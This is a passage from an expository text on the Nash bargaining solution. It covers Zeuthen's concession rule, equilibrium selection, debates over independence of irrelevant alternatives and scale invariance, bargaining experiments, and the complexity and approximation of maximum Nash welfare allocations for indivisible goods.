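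If strategies can depend on past offers, even immediate agreement is not certain. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein note that when several equilibria exist, the parties may refuse some offers before they agree, which wastes part of the gains. In their example, both parties lose the same small fixed amount per unit of time, and the delay can persist even when there is almost no time between offers.

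Convexity guarantees a unique equilibrium but isn't required for one. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein note that when the parties divide a single good, it is enough for the logarithms of both utility functions to be concave. This condition is closely related to the log-convexity that Qin and colleagues used to rule out ties. The nightclub and the yoga studio meet the concavity condition, so alternating offers lead them to a volume of about 1/3 if they are equally patient.

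Gaps between deals are a harder problem than dents in the set of deals. Suppose two people can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and each round of delay reduces the value of a share by less than 1 per cent. Every division is then an equilibrium outcome. A person who expects 30 cents will refuse 29, because waiting one round for 30 loses less than a cent of value. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein doubt that this matters much, since people usually judge money more finely than the loss from delay. Their reply is plausible when the smallest unit is a cent, but not when people are dividing a house and a piano.

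In the Nice-or-Die domain, each of the three offers is an equilibrium if the chance p of collapse after a refusal is below about 46 per cent. For example, if both programs always propose the nice offer, a program offered 160 prefers to refuse and propose the nice offer itself, since (1 − p) × 299 is more than 160. So the small risks that lead to Nash's solution on a convex set do not determine which of the three offers the programs agree on here.

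### Who has less to lose from a breakdown

In 1930, twenty years before Nash's paper, the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed a rule for who should make the next concession. Suppose party 1 has proposed (6, 6) and party 2 has proposed (3, 10). If party 1 gives in, its gain falls from 6 to 3. Insisting is better for party 1 as long as the chance of a breakdown is below

(6 − 3)/6 = 0.5.

This is party 1's *risk limit*. Party 2's is (10 − 6)/10 = 0.4. Under Zeuthen's rule, the party with the lower risk limit concedes, which here is party 2. Party 2 would lose more units by conceding than party 1 would, but a smaller share of what it is asking for.

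The rule favours the larger Nash product. If party 1 proposes (x₁, x₂) and party 2 proposes (y₁, y₂), then party 1 has the higher risk limit when

1 − y₁/x₁ > 1 − x₂/y₂,

which is the same as x₁x₂ > y₁y₂. In the example, the products are 36 and 30.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein turned the rule into a procedure for programs that choose from a finite list of deals. Both programs make proposals at the same time, each starting with its favourite among the Pareto optimal deals that harm neither side. Neither may offer the other less than it did before. The program with the lower risk limit makes the smallest concession that means the other must concede next. If neither concedes at the same step, the talks fail. Bill and Jack would proceed as follows in Nash's barter.

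| Bill's proposal | Product | Jack's proposal | Product | Who concedes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (18, 0) | 0 | (2, 8) | 16 | Bill |
| (16, 2) | 32 | (2, 8) | 16 | Jack |
| (16, 2) | 32 | (6, 7) | 42 | Bill |
| (14, 4) | 56 | (6, 7) | 42 | Jack |
| (14, 4) | 56 | (12, 5) | 60 | Bill |
| (12, 5) | 60 | (12, 5) | 60 | Nobody |

In his last concession, Jack skips the deal worth (8, 6), because its product of 48 would leave him with the lower risk limit. Zlotkin and Rosenschein credit Harsanyi with the theorem that two parties who follow this strategy always reach a deal with the largest product. The theorem does not require a convex set of deals, but the parties must know each other's utilities and be able to skip over deals.

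Parties who concede only a little at a time may get stuck. On the dented edge, they can move from their favourite deals to (8, 2) and (2, 8), where the products tie at 16. Any small concession from there lowers the product, so it does not oblige the other side to concede next. Dias and Vetschera give another example in *Multiple local optima in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining*. A seller asks for a price of 1 and an eager buyer offers 0.45. The seller then drops straight to 0.54, the buyer rises to 0.47, and after further concessions they agree on 0.50, where the product has a local peak. The product has a higher peak at a lower price, but the buyer would have had to reduce the offer to reach it.

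Dias and Vetschera proved that this cannot happen if both utilities are concave, or if they take some common convex forms, such as powers of the price. It can happen if a party's utility changes abruptly at a price that party had counted on. They found it more common when the two parties' expectations are incompatible.

Ties are a problem even for parties who can skip over deals. In the Nice-or-Die domain, both programs begin with a risk limit of 0.84, so both must concede. The nice offer's product is too small to make the other program concede next, so each program proposes the other's favourite. Under Zlotkin and Rosenschein's procedure they then toss a coin, and each gains 580 on average. But if A knows that B is about to concede, A does better to hold firm and take 1,000. Zlotkin and Rosenschein recognised that Zeuthen's strategy is not an equilibrium at such a last step.

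They repaired it by having each program choose at random whether to concede at the last step, with probabilities that make conceding and refusing equally good for the other. In the Nice-or-Die domain, each program refuses to concede about 72 per cent of the time. The talks fail in about 52 per cent of cases, and each program gains about 276 on average, less than the 299 it would get from the nice offer. If the programs can propose lotteries from the start, Zeuthen's strategy is an equilibrium without this repair.

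One can also object that Zeuthen's rule assumes what Nash's solution needs. Harsanyi studied a shorter game in which each party makes one demand and then decides whether to concede. If the demands are (6, 6) and (3, 10), the game has three equilibria. In one, party 2 concedes and party 1 holds firm. In another, party 1 concedes and party 2 holds firm. The third involves chance. The structure of the game allows all three, so Harsanyi needed further principles of rationality to defend Zeuthen's choice among them. The Nash product therefore comes from the principle used to choose an equilibrium, not from the structure of the game.

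### Choosing a minimum

Dave de Jonge's *A New Bargaining Solution for Finite Offer Spaces* (2023) uses a similar game but chooses among its equilibria differently. In this *concession game*, each of the two programs picks the worst offer it will accept from a finite list. If no offer is acceptable to both, the talks fail.

Suppose the only offers are (40, 60) and (60, 40), and both programs get nothing if they disagree. If both are willing to concede, assume each offer is equally likely to become the deal, so each program gains 50 on average.

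| | Program 2 holds firm | Program 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|
| **Program 1 holds firm** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **Program 1 concedes** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one program holds firm and the other concedes. In the third, each holds firm with probability 1/5, the talks fail 4 per cent of the time, and each program gains 48 on average.

With n Pareto optimal offers that benefit both programs, the game has 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria. A program never chooses a minimum that its opponent never chooses, because it could raise its minimum to the next one its opponent does choose without losing any agreements. So both programs choose among the same group of offers. For each group, exactly one set of probabilities leaves both programs indifferent among the offers in it. There are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty groups, so three offers give seven equilibria and ten offers give 1,023.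 The count is the same if two conceding programs each get only the minimum they chose.

De Jonge chooses among these equilibria from the point of view of a designer whose program is equally likely to play either side. If an equilibrium gives the two sides utilities *a* and *b*, the program gets (*a* + *b*)/2 on average. The designers of both programs should therefore want the equilibrium with the largest sum. This assumes that the two sides' utilities share a scale, which Nash's rule does not require.

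The argument can fail when the game is symmetric. The offers (40, 60) and (60, 40) are mirror images with the same sum, so two copies of the same program could not tell which of them should concede. De Jonge therefore discards any equilibrium that differs from its mirror image. In the Nice-or-Die domain, this removes both selfish offers, although each has a sum of 1,160. The only remaining equilibrium that does not involve chance is the nice offer, which gives each program 299.

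Equilibria that involve chance complicate this result. Suppose again that when both programs accept more than one offer, the two minimums they chose are equally likely to become the deal. In one symmetric equilibrium, each program insists on its favourite about 30 per cent of the time, insists on at least the nice offer 38 per cent of the time, and otherwise accepts anything. The talks fail about 32 per cent of the time, but each program still gains about 321 on average, more than from the nice offer. If two conceding programs instead get only their minimums, the equilibria that involve all three offers or only the two selfish ones give each program just 160, and the nice offer is the best that remains. So whether the nice offer is chosen depends on the rule for what happens when both programs concede, which has little to do with fairness.

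The equal-role argument also depends on exact symmetry. If B's favourite offer is worth 1,001 to B instead of 1,000, it no longer has a mirror image. Its gains have the largest sum, 1,161, so the argument selects it, and A's gain drops from 299 to 160. The product rule also selects B's favourite here, so de Jonge's argument does not avoid the sudden jump.

The change benefits a designer whose program plays both sides equally often, because the program's average gain nearly doubles, from 299 to 580.5. The extra unit itself is worth almost nothing, but it lets the two programs agree on who should concede. Any other public difference, such as whose name comes first in the alphabet, could do the same if both designers had adopted the same convention. The higher average doesn't help an owner whose program negotiates only once, on the losing side.

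## Whether unchosen deals and utility scales should matter

The product rule's result does not depend on unchosen deals (independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA) or on the units of each party's utility (scale invariance). Its rivals all give up either IIA or scale invariance. Anyone choosing between these rules has to decide whether removing an unchosen deal or changing the units should change the answer.

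### Missing deals and what each side can claim

Nash defended IIA by arguing that two people who would agree on a deal should also be willing to ignore the other deals. A long-standing objection is that the other deals affect what each side can claim. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discussed this objection in *Games and Decisions* (1957). Someone who accepts 6 when another deal would have given her 10 has made a concession and can ask for one in return, but accepting 6 is not a concession if the deal worth 10 was never possible.

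Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-person bargaining*, illustrate the problem with a restaurant. A man dining alone who prefers steak to roast beef would be odd to switch to roast beef on hearing that there is also shrimp. But suppose Ann and Ben must order the same dish to get a club discount. Ann likes steak best, then roast beef, then shrimp, and Ben's ranking is the reverse. If the kitchen has only steak and roast beef, they might well settle on steak. If it also has shrimp, they are likely to compromise on roast beef, even though neither of them orders the shrimp.

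Suppose the dishes give Ann and Ben the following gains. We divide each person's gain by that person's best gain, and the last two columns show the smaller of the two fractions.

| Dish | Ann's gain | Ben's gain | Nash product | Smaller fraction, with shrimp on the menu | Smaller fraction, without shrimp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | 10 | 4 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Roast beef | 6 | 6 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
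| Shrimp | 3 | 10 | 30 | 0.30 | – |

The product rule picks steak from both menus. Nagahisa and Tanaka's rule, which maximises the smaller fraction, picks roast beef when shrimp is on the menu and steak when it isn't.

A defender of IIA can reply that Ben never had the shrimp to give up. He could get it at the club price only with Ann's consent, and if they fail to agree, he is in the same position with either menu. Rules that respond to unchosen deals also give people a reason to add deals they don't expect to be chosen. Under Nagahisa and Tanaka's rule, Ben gains 2 by persuading the kitchen to offer shrimp, even if he knows he and Ann will never order it. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2021), in *The Attraction and Compromise Effects in Bargaining*, mention hiring committees that choose from two or three applicants. A committee member could nominate someone the others would never accept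 to make her favourite look like a compromise. Under the product rule, adding a deal changes the answer only if the rule picks the new deal.

The dispute matters more when there are few deals. If two people divide $100 and a law caps the first person's share at $99, Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule moves only about 25 cents from the first person to the second. On a finite list, removing one deal can take away a party's only good option. In the Nice-or-Die domain, Nagahisa and Tanaka's rule picks the nice offer, worth 299 to each of the programs A and B. If A's favourite offer is removed, A's best possible gain drops from 1,000 to 299, and the rule switches to B's favourite, which gives A only 160. A then loses almost half its gain because of the removal of an offer it was not getting anyway. But if an arbitrator follows IIA and keeps the nice offer, B gives up 70 per cent of its best possible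 gain for the sake of an opponent that can no longer get more than 299.

### A weaker condition and the rules it allows

In *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, Nakamura (2025) objects that IIA keeps the choice fixed even when removing deals shifts bargaining power. *Weak IIA* requires this only when all parties have equal best gains before the removal and equal best gains after it. Combined with scale invariance, it covers every removal that leaves all the best gains unchanged or lowers them all by the same percentage. Taking shrimp off the menu lowers Ben's best gain from 10 to 6 but leaves Ann's at 10, so weak IIA allows the switch from roast beef to steak.

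Nakamura combines weak IIA with scale invariance, anonymity, continuity and a Pareto condition. The Pareto condition requires every picked deal to be weakly Pareto optimal and at least one to be fully Pareto optimal. Every rule that meets these conditions expresses each party's gain as a fraction of its best gain, then ranks deals by a score based on these fractions. The score must treat the parties alike, change continuously, rise when everyone's fraction rises, and double when all the fractions double. The smallest fraction is one such score, and the sum of the fractions, which relative utilitarianism uses, is another. For n parties, the nth root of the Nash product also qualifies, and it ranks deals in the same order as the product itself.

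Some of these rules lie between Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. They use a set W of possible weights for the parties and judge each deal by its lowest weighted product:

maximise the minimum, over all weights w in W, of (x₁/m₁)^w₁ × … × (xₙ/mₙ)^wₙ,

where mᵢ is party i's best gain. If W contains only equal weights, this is Nash's rule. If W contains all possible weights, the lowest weighted product puts all the weight on the party with the smallest fraction, which gives Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule in its finite form. Suppose instead that Ann's and Ben's weights can each be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. With shrimp on the menu, roast beef scores 0.60, steak 0.58 and shrimp 0.49. Without it, steak scores 0.78 and roast beef 0.74. So this rule also switches from roast beef to steak when shrimp is unavailable.

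Nakamura derives this form from two further conditions on choosing production methods whose output grows over several periods. The first is that the choice must not depend on how many periods the arbitrator looks ahead. The second is that if two methods tie when everyone's best gains are equal, using one after the other must be at least as good as using either throughout.

The formula can rank the deals on a finite list, but Nakamura's theorem assumes free disposal, so it does not prove that these are the only suitable rules for such lists. The conditions also don't determine W, so an arbitrator who rejects full IIA must still decide how much extra weight to give the party with the smaller fraction. In the restaurant example, that decision determines whether Ann and Ben eat steak or roast beef.

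Nakamura also points out that the case against IIA fails if the arbitrator already has a fixed measure of social welfare. Such a measure ranks steak against roast beef regardless of what else is on the menu. But scale invariance then becomes doubtful, because a fixed measure can depend on how much each person gains. One can keep full IIA and require only that the choice stay the same when everyone's utilities are multiplied by the same number. This leads to a similar family of rules based on the gains themselves, which includes Nash's rule, a version of the egalitarian rule that maximises the smallest gain, and the rule that maximises the sum of the gains.

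### When utilities share a unit

As in Bill and Jack's barter, changing one party's unit can reverse a comparison of sums but not of products. Suppose two parties can choose between deals that give them gains of (3, 10) and (6, 6). The first deal has the larger sum, 13 to 12, but the second has the larger product, 36 to 30. If we halve party 2's numbers, the second deal has both the larger sum, 9 to 8, and the larger product, 18 to 15.

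For Nash, the original and the halved numbers describe the same preferences. If those preferences are all the arbitrator knows, a rule that depends on the choice of numbers is arbitrary. Scale invariance also removes one incentive to exaggerate. If the arbitrator maximises the sum, party 1 can get (6, 6) instead of (3, 10) by multiplying all its reported utilities by 10. Under the product rule, this would not change which deal is chosen.

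Sometimes, however, the arbitrator can compare how much each side stands to gain. Suppose a nurse has one dose of painkiller left for two patients, one with a broken leg and the other with a mild headache. If lotteries are allowed, Nash's rule selects a fair coin toss, as it did for the heirs' house, however much worse the broken leg feels. A nurse who can see the difference has good reason to reject scale invariance. The designer of a program that plays both sides equally often can also add up the two sides' utilities, as in de Jonge's equal-role argument, because the program's owner receives both.

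Money is a shared unit too, although equal amounts may not bring equal benefit. Nydegger and Owen note that a dollar might mean more to a very poor person than a million dollars to a billionaire. If two parties value money in proportion to the amount and can pay each other, Nash's rule gives them equal profits, so it does not matter whether the arbitrator compares their profits. The conflict arises when both can see what a deal is worth in money but cannot pay each other.

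### Bargaining over chips, tickets and hens

Nydegger and Owen created such a conflict in an experiment with 60 male students, who bargained face to face in pairs. They asked ten pairs to divide 60 poker chips, worth 2 cents each to one player and 1 cent each to the other. If money measures utility, this is the problem of dividing a dollar with utility measured in different units, so Nash's rule gives each player 30 chips, worth 60 and 30 cents. All ten pairs instead gave 20 chips to the player with the more valuable chips and 40 to the other, so each earned 40 cents.

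Money may not measure utility, though, because people differ in their attitudes to risk. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, describe how their 1979 experiment dealt with this problem. Players bargained over lottery tickets, and a player with 40 per cent of the tickets had a 40 per cent chance of winning a personal prize. Since each player could only win the prize or get nothing, the chance of winning measured the player's utility whatever her attitude to risk. Changing the size of a prize therefore only changed the units of that player's utility.

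When both prizes were $1, the players split the tickets equally. In another game, one player's prize was $1.25 and the other's was $3.75. The eight pairs whose members knew only their own prizes still divided the tickets almost equally. In the 11 pairs who knew both prizes, the share of tickets that went to the player with the smaller prize was, on average, 34.6 percentage points larger than the other player's. A difference of 50 points would have made their expected winnings equal.

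Roth and Malouf's later experiment, with 46 pairs, suggests that players equalise whatever they can both see. The earlier result seemed to suggest instead that people obey scale invariance unless they can compare prizes. In some of the later games, each chip player 2 received meant two fewer for player 1, so player 1 could have up to 150 chips and player 2 up to 75. Nash's rule gives them 75 and 37.5, but pairs who knew only the value of their own chips usually took 50 each. When both players knew that player 2's chips were worth three times as much as player 1's, the agreements moved towards equal money.

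But few players gave up gains to achieve equality. In another game, Roth and Malouf let one player have up to 60 per cent of the tickets and the other up to 30 per cent. The egalitarian rule would give each 30 per cent. Only one of the 19 pairs chose that split, and 17 took the full 60 and 30 per cent.

In a larger experiment, Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, had 210 people in Paris and Tokyo bargain in pairs over 150 virtual hens and paid them for the eggs. Each pair had five minutes and could chat freely. When every hen laid one egg, 90 of the 105 pairs took 75 hens each. When one person's hens laid two eggs instead, scale invariance would have kept the split at 75 each, but the most common deal gave that person 50 hens and the other 100, so both earned the same.

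Many people even accepted less money than they would have received by walking away. In one treatment, a farmer would earn 180 units without a deal but only 100 under an equal division. About half of the agreements in that treatment gave someone less than they would have earned without a deal. Over all 12 treatments, the rule closest to the observed deals on average was *deal-me-out*. This rule equalises earnings unless that would leave someone worse off than disagreement, in which case that person gets exactly her disagreement payoff and the other gets the rest.

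### Adding and removing options

IIA did better in these experiments. When Nydegger and Owen asked another ten pairs to divide a dollar but limited one player to 60 cents, all ten still split it equally. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would have given that player only 37.5 cents. Similar limits had no significant effect in Roth and Malouf's chip experiment. Navarro and Veszteg taxed one farmer's earnings above a certain level. The tax generally had no significant effect when the deals people usually reached kept that farmer's earnings below the level.

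Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, consider the 60-cent limit a weak test because an equal split of a dollar is so obvious, and so hard to improve on, that people would probably choose it whatever else was available. They therefore had 112 people bargain over two or three fixed contracts. In most of the games, no contract was both equal and had the largest total. The players could chat and had two minutes to agree. With contracts worth (50, 50), (40, 70) and (70, 40), 71 per cent of pairs chose the equal one. Without (70, 40), 61 per cent did.

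Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) implies that removing a rival contract should not make the equal one less popular. Yet across all 11 such comparisons, an average of 40 per cent of pairs chose the equal contract when there were three contracts, and 35 per cent when there were two. The effect was small and did not appear every time. When the equal contract was worth (70, 70), for example, more pairs chose it from two contracts than from three.

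Many pairs also created their own lottery when the two unequal contracts were mirror images. They played rock-paper-scissors in the chat to choose one, and almost always kept to the result although nothing forced them to. Pairs with only one unequal contract, and so no tie to break, almost never did this.

In a 2021 study, Galeotti and colleagues tested added contracts more systematically, with 272 people in the first experiment and new participants in the second. The table shows how many pairs chose (65, 55) when the main alternative was (40, 120).

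| Added contract | Chose (65, 55), first experiment | Chose (65, 55), second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 72% |
| (120, 40) | 88% | 81% |
| (55, 45) | 88% | 89% |
| (50, 50) | 73% | Not tested |

Adding (120, 40) makes (65, 55) a compromise. Adding (55, 45), which is worse for both players, makes (65, 55) look good by comparison. Almost nobody chose either addition. The equal contract worth (50, 50) did not help in the same way, since 14 per cent of pairs chose it. Added contracts had no significant effect when one of the original contracts was worth (80, 80), because almost every pair chose that contract anyway. It was equal and had the largest total.

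Weak IIA allows the effect of adding (120, 40), because that deal raises player 1's best gain from 65 to 120. Nagahisa and Tanaka's rule predicts that adding it will switch the outcome from (40, 120) to (65, 55). But adding (55, 45) leaves both players' best gains unchanged, so its effect violates weak IIA as well as IIA.

### Predicting deals and recommending them

The evidence against scale invariance is striking, but it assumes that players care only about their own winnings. If a player dislikes unequal earnings, her utility also depends on what the other player gets. If both of Nydegger and Owen's players would rather have no deal than an unequal one, the deal that gives each 40 cents is the only one that benefits both, so Nash's rule picks it. Using lottery tickets does not solve this problem, because a player's chance of winning measures her utility only if she does not care what the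 other player wins.

The evidence against IIA is less striking but harder to explain away. A dislike of inequality could explain why most pairs prefer (65, 55) to (40, 120), but not why more of them do so when (55, 45) is also available. Galeotti and colleagues point out that no preferences in which a contract's value depends only on that contract can explain this effect. The product rule therefore fails to predict it even if one measures people's utilities correctly.

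None of this shows what an arbitrator should recommend, since people may bargain in ways they would not defend on reflection. An arbitrator could argue that (120, 40) matters because player 1 gives up a chance of 120 by accepting 65. The arbitrator would find it much harder to justify changing a recommendation because someone added (55, 45), which both players like less than (65, 55). Likewise, players equalised chips when they did not know each other's earnings, but this does not show that equal numbers of chips are fair.

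Behaviour does show which recommendations people are likely to accept, which matters if the arbitrator cannot enforce them. In 64 per cent of the pairs that failed to agree in Navarro and Veszteg's experiment, the player who would get less from disagreement refused to earn less than the other player, even when offered more than they would get without a deal. An arbitrator who recommends an unequal division of money because it has the largest Nash product should expect some people to reject it, even if they lose money by doing so.

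## Computing the best product when goods cannot be divided

On a convex set, a computer can find the Nash solution quickly. Because logarithms turn a product into a sum, the deal with the largest product also maximises

ln(x₁ − d₁) + … + ln(xₙ − dₙ)

among the deals from which every party gains. Mathematicians call this task a *convex programme*, because it maximises a concave function over a convex set. A deal that beats all nearby deals then beats all distant ones too. Suppose some distant deal y had a larger sum of logarithms than x. Because the logarithm is concave, every point on the way from x to y, however close to x, would also have a larger sum than x. So a program can start from any deal and keep making small improvements until none is left. On a set with a dent, the same method can stop at a lower peak, as the seller and buyer did in Dias and Vetschera's example.

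*Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game* (Vazirani, 2010) gives a condition under which the calculation takes *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A program must be able to check quickly whether a point is feasible and, if it isn't, find a flat surface that separates it from the feasible set. The ellipsoid method, which encloses the solution in a series of shrinking ellipsoids, can then approximate it to any desired accuracy. Vazirani also showed that linear programming can find the exact solution when there are two parties and linear constraints describe their deals. With three parties, the exact solution may involve irrational numbers.

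Qualcomm built a method for such problems into chips for 3G base stations, which share connection time among users by maximising the product of their data rates. When engineers let users set a minimum rate, the stations had to maximise the product of the gains above these minimums. The method then became unstable because it divided by each user's gain, which could be close to zero or negative partway through the calculation.

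### Two people and a list of whole goods

Suppose Ann and Ben must divide five goods that they both value at 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, and both get nothing if they disagree. The goods are worth 30 in total. If Ann's share is worth x, Ben's is worth 30 − x, and the product is

x(30 − x) = 225 − (x − 15)².

The product reaches 225 only if both shares are worth exactly 15. That is possible here because 8 + 7 = 6 + 5 + 4.

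If two people have identical tastes and the goods are worth T in total to each of them, the product is at most T²/4, and it reaches that limit only if the goods split into two groups of equal value. A method that always finds the largest product would therefore also show whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with the same total, which is the *partition problem*. This problem is *NP-complete*, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't. Maximising the Nash product is therefore *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as all of these problems, even for two people with identical tastes.

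Moving one good at a time doesn't always lead to the best division. Suppose Ann and Ben go through the goods from the most valuable to the least, and each good goes to whoever has less so far. Ann gets the 8, Ben gets the 7 and the 6, and Ann gets the 5. They are now tied at 13, and if Ann gets the 4, the product is 17 × 13 = 221. Moving any single good to the other person would not raise the product, but swapping Ann's 8 for Ben's 6 would raise it to 225.

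### Worst cases and ordinary cases

NP-hardness describes how the work grows on the hardest lists of goods, and many real lists are short. With n people and m goods, there are nᵐ allocations. A computer can check all 512 in Nash's barter example almost instantly, but 5 people and 15 goods give about 30 billion.

A program can find the exact best product for two people, even with a long list of goods, if their values are whole numbers of moderate size. On the fair-division website Spliddit, users divide 1,000 points among the goods. For Ann and Ben, a program could take the goods one at a time and record, for each total Ann could have so far, the highest total Ben could have with it. The record never has more than 1,001 entries. With 100 goods, the program would take a few hundred thousand steps, although there are more than 10³⁰ allocations. The problem is therefore hard for two people only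 if the values include very large numbers.

With more people, the record needs an entry for every combination of totals and soon becomes too long. If the number of people can grow, the problem is hard even when all the values are small. Nevertheless, in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019) wrote a program for Spliddit's point system that solved problems with 50 people and 150 goods in under 30 seconds. Other methods they tried could not solve problems with 5 people and 15 goods within a minute. NP-hardness is therefore a poor reason to avoid maximizing the product when dividing an inheritance.

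### How close a fast method can get

For larger problems, researchers look for polynomial-time methods that always come close to the best result. They measure closeness by the geometric mean of the parties' utilities, which is the nth root of the Nash product for n parties. A method with a factor of 1.45 always reaches at least 1/1.45, or 69 per cent, of the best geometric mean. With ten parties, the product itself could still be about 40 times smaller than the best one, because the factor is raised to the tenth power.

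For two people, a program can get as close to the best product as one likes by treating nearly equal totals in its record as the same. This doesn't extend to an arbitrary number of people. *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (2026) credits Lee with proving that, for additive values, some gap must remain unless every NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time solution, and Cole and Gkatzelis with the first method that guaranteed a result within a fixed factor of the best.

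Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish (2017), in *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations*, lowered the factor to e^(1/e), or about 1.445. An example shows where this number comes from. Eight heirs share five houses, each worth 1,000 to everyone, and 24 chairs, each worth 1. The best allocation gives five heirs a house each and the other three heirs eight chairs each. If the houses are allocated the same way but every heir gets three chairs, the product is about 19 times smaller and the geometric mean about 1.44 times smaller, because 15 of the 24 chairs go to heirs with houses, whose totals barely rise.

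It took nine years to improve on this factor. In *A Better-than-$e^{1/e}$ Approximation Algorithm*, Viswanathan (2026) showed that the previous analysis loses the full factor only in cases like the one with houses and chairs. The new method first allocates most of the large goods, then shifts small goods towards people who missed out. Aggarwal, Vaish and Yadav (2026) report in *Easier, but Not Easy* that Viswanathan estimates the improvement at about 10⁻⁸⁰, so the result matters because it shows that a factor below 1.445 is possible.

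*Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP* (Viswanathan, 2026) also raised the lower limit on the factor, from about 1.069 to 1.076. The new limit depends on the unique games conjecture, a widely used but unproved assumption about which problems are hard to approximate. The proof again uses large and small goods, constructing problems in which it is hard to tell whether all the small goods can go to people who get no large good.

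Fast methods do worse when the value of a bundle is not the sum of the values of its goods. Values are *submodular* if a good adds less to a bundle the more the bundle already contains, as a second umbrella adds less than the first. They are *subadditive* if two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their values. The table gives the factors for parties with equal weights. They come from *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), *Cycle Cancellation for Submodular Fractional Allocations and Applications* (Chekuri, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025), and Viswanathan's two papers.

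| Values | Best guaranteed factor | No fast method can beat |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Just under 1.445 | 1.069, or 1.076 under the conjecture |
| Submodular | 3.56 | 1.58 |
| Submodular, fixed number of parties | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Subadditive | A larger constant | 2 |

The guarantee for subadditive values assumes that the program can query each party about which bundle it would buy at given prices. Even with two parties, beating the factor of 2 would take exponentially many such queries. For unequal weights, Chen and colleagues guarantee a factor that grows as the weights become more unequal and can reach the order of √n. OpenAI's models supplied the main ideas for their method.

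*NP-Hardness of Approximating Nash Social Welfare with Supermodular Valuations* (2025) proves that even approximating the best product is NP-hard when goods complement each other, as when a left shoe is worth little without the right one.

Aggarwal and colleagues studied additive values where each good is worth more to a person than all the goods that person ranks lower combined. If all n people have identical values, the solution is to give the n − 1 best goods to different people and everything else to the last person. If their values differ, the problem is still NP-hard for large groups, even when everyone ranks the goods in the same order. For differing values, they found an exact method that runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of people.

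### Envy up to one good

When people can divide every good, an allocation with the largest product leaves nobody preferring another person's bundle. With whole goods, some envy may be unavoidable, since only one of two heirs can have the house. Caragiannis and colleagues showed that an allocation with the largest product is still *envy-free up to one good*, or *EF1*, which means that whenever one person envies another's bundle, removing some single good from that bundle would end the envy.

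An allocation with the largest product is called a *maximum Nash welfare allocation*. If no allocation gives everyone something of value, the definition is to maximise the number of people who get something of value, then maximise the product among those people. Every such allocation is both envy-free up to one good (EF1) and Pareto optimal. When the product is positive, Pareto optimality follows because any Pareto improvement would increase the product.

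The proof of EF1 moves one good. Suppose Ann would envy Ben even after the removal of any one good from his bundle. Let A be the value of Ann's bundle to her, A′ the value of Ben's bundle to Ann, and B its value to Ben. For each of Ben's goods that Ann values, divide its value to Ben by its value to Ann. Take the good with the smallest ratio, and call its value *a* to Ann and *b* to Ben. Giving it to Ann multiplies the product by

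(1 + a/A)(1 − b/B),

which is more than 1 exactly when (b/a)(A + a) < B.

The smallest ratio is no larger than the ratio for the whole bundle, so b/a ≤ B/A′. Ann would envy Ben even without this good, so A + a < A′. Together, these give (b/a)(A + a) < B. The move therefore raises the product, which is impossible if the product was already the largest. If Ann started with nothing, the product was zero, and a similar argument covers that case.

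Suppose Ann values a painting at 8, a clock at 3 and a vase at 2, and Ben values them at 9, 4 and 1. The table leaves out the two allocations that give everything to one person.

| Ann gets | Ben gets | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Product | EF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, vase | Painting | 5 | 9 | 45 | Yes |
| Painting | Clock, vase | 8 | 5 | 40 | Yes |
| Painting, vase | Clock | 10 | 4 | 40 | Yes |
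| Clock | Painting, vase | 3 | 10 | 30 | Yes |
| Vase | Painting, clock | 2 | 13 | 26 | No |
| Painting, clock | Vase | 11 | 1 | 11 | No |

In the best allocation, Ann envies Ben for the painting, but he has nothing else. If Ann had only the vase and Ben had the painting and the clock, she would envy him even without the painting, because she prefers the clock to the vase. The ratio of Ben's value to Ann's is smaller for the painting (9/8) than for the clock (4/3), and giving Ann the painting raises the product from 26 to 40.

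EF1 is a weak condition when there are few goods. If two heirs divide a house and a piano that they both value, it requires only that each get one of them. It is more demanding when there are many goods of similar value. In January 2016, a Spliddit user who had to divide more than 30 pieces of furniture with three brothers tried a test case with three people and five goods, each worth 200 points to everyone. The site's old method gave one person three goods and the others one each. This allocation is not EF1, and the product of the three people's values is 24 million, compared with 32 million if two people get two goods each and the third gets one. Spliddit switched to the maximum Nash welfare allocation that May.

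Caragiannis and colleagues also compared each person's result with her *maximin share*, the most she could be sure of if she divided the goods into n bundles and got the worst one. The maximum Nash welfare allocation guarantees her at least a fraction

2 / (1 + √(4n − 3))

of this share, and no larger fraction holds in general. For two people it is about 62 per cent, and for three it is half. In 1,281 real problems from Spliddit, everyone got the full share more than 95 per cent of the time, and nobody ever got less than three quarters of it.

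An allocation that only approximates the largest product may not be EF1 or Pareto optimal. Barman and colleagues' method always finds an allocation that has both properties and is within a factor of 1.445. It runs in polynomial time if the values are not too large.

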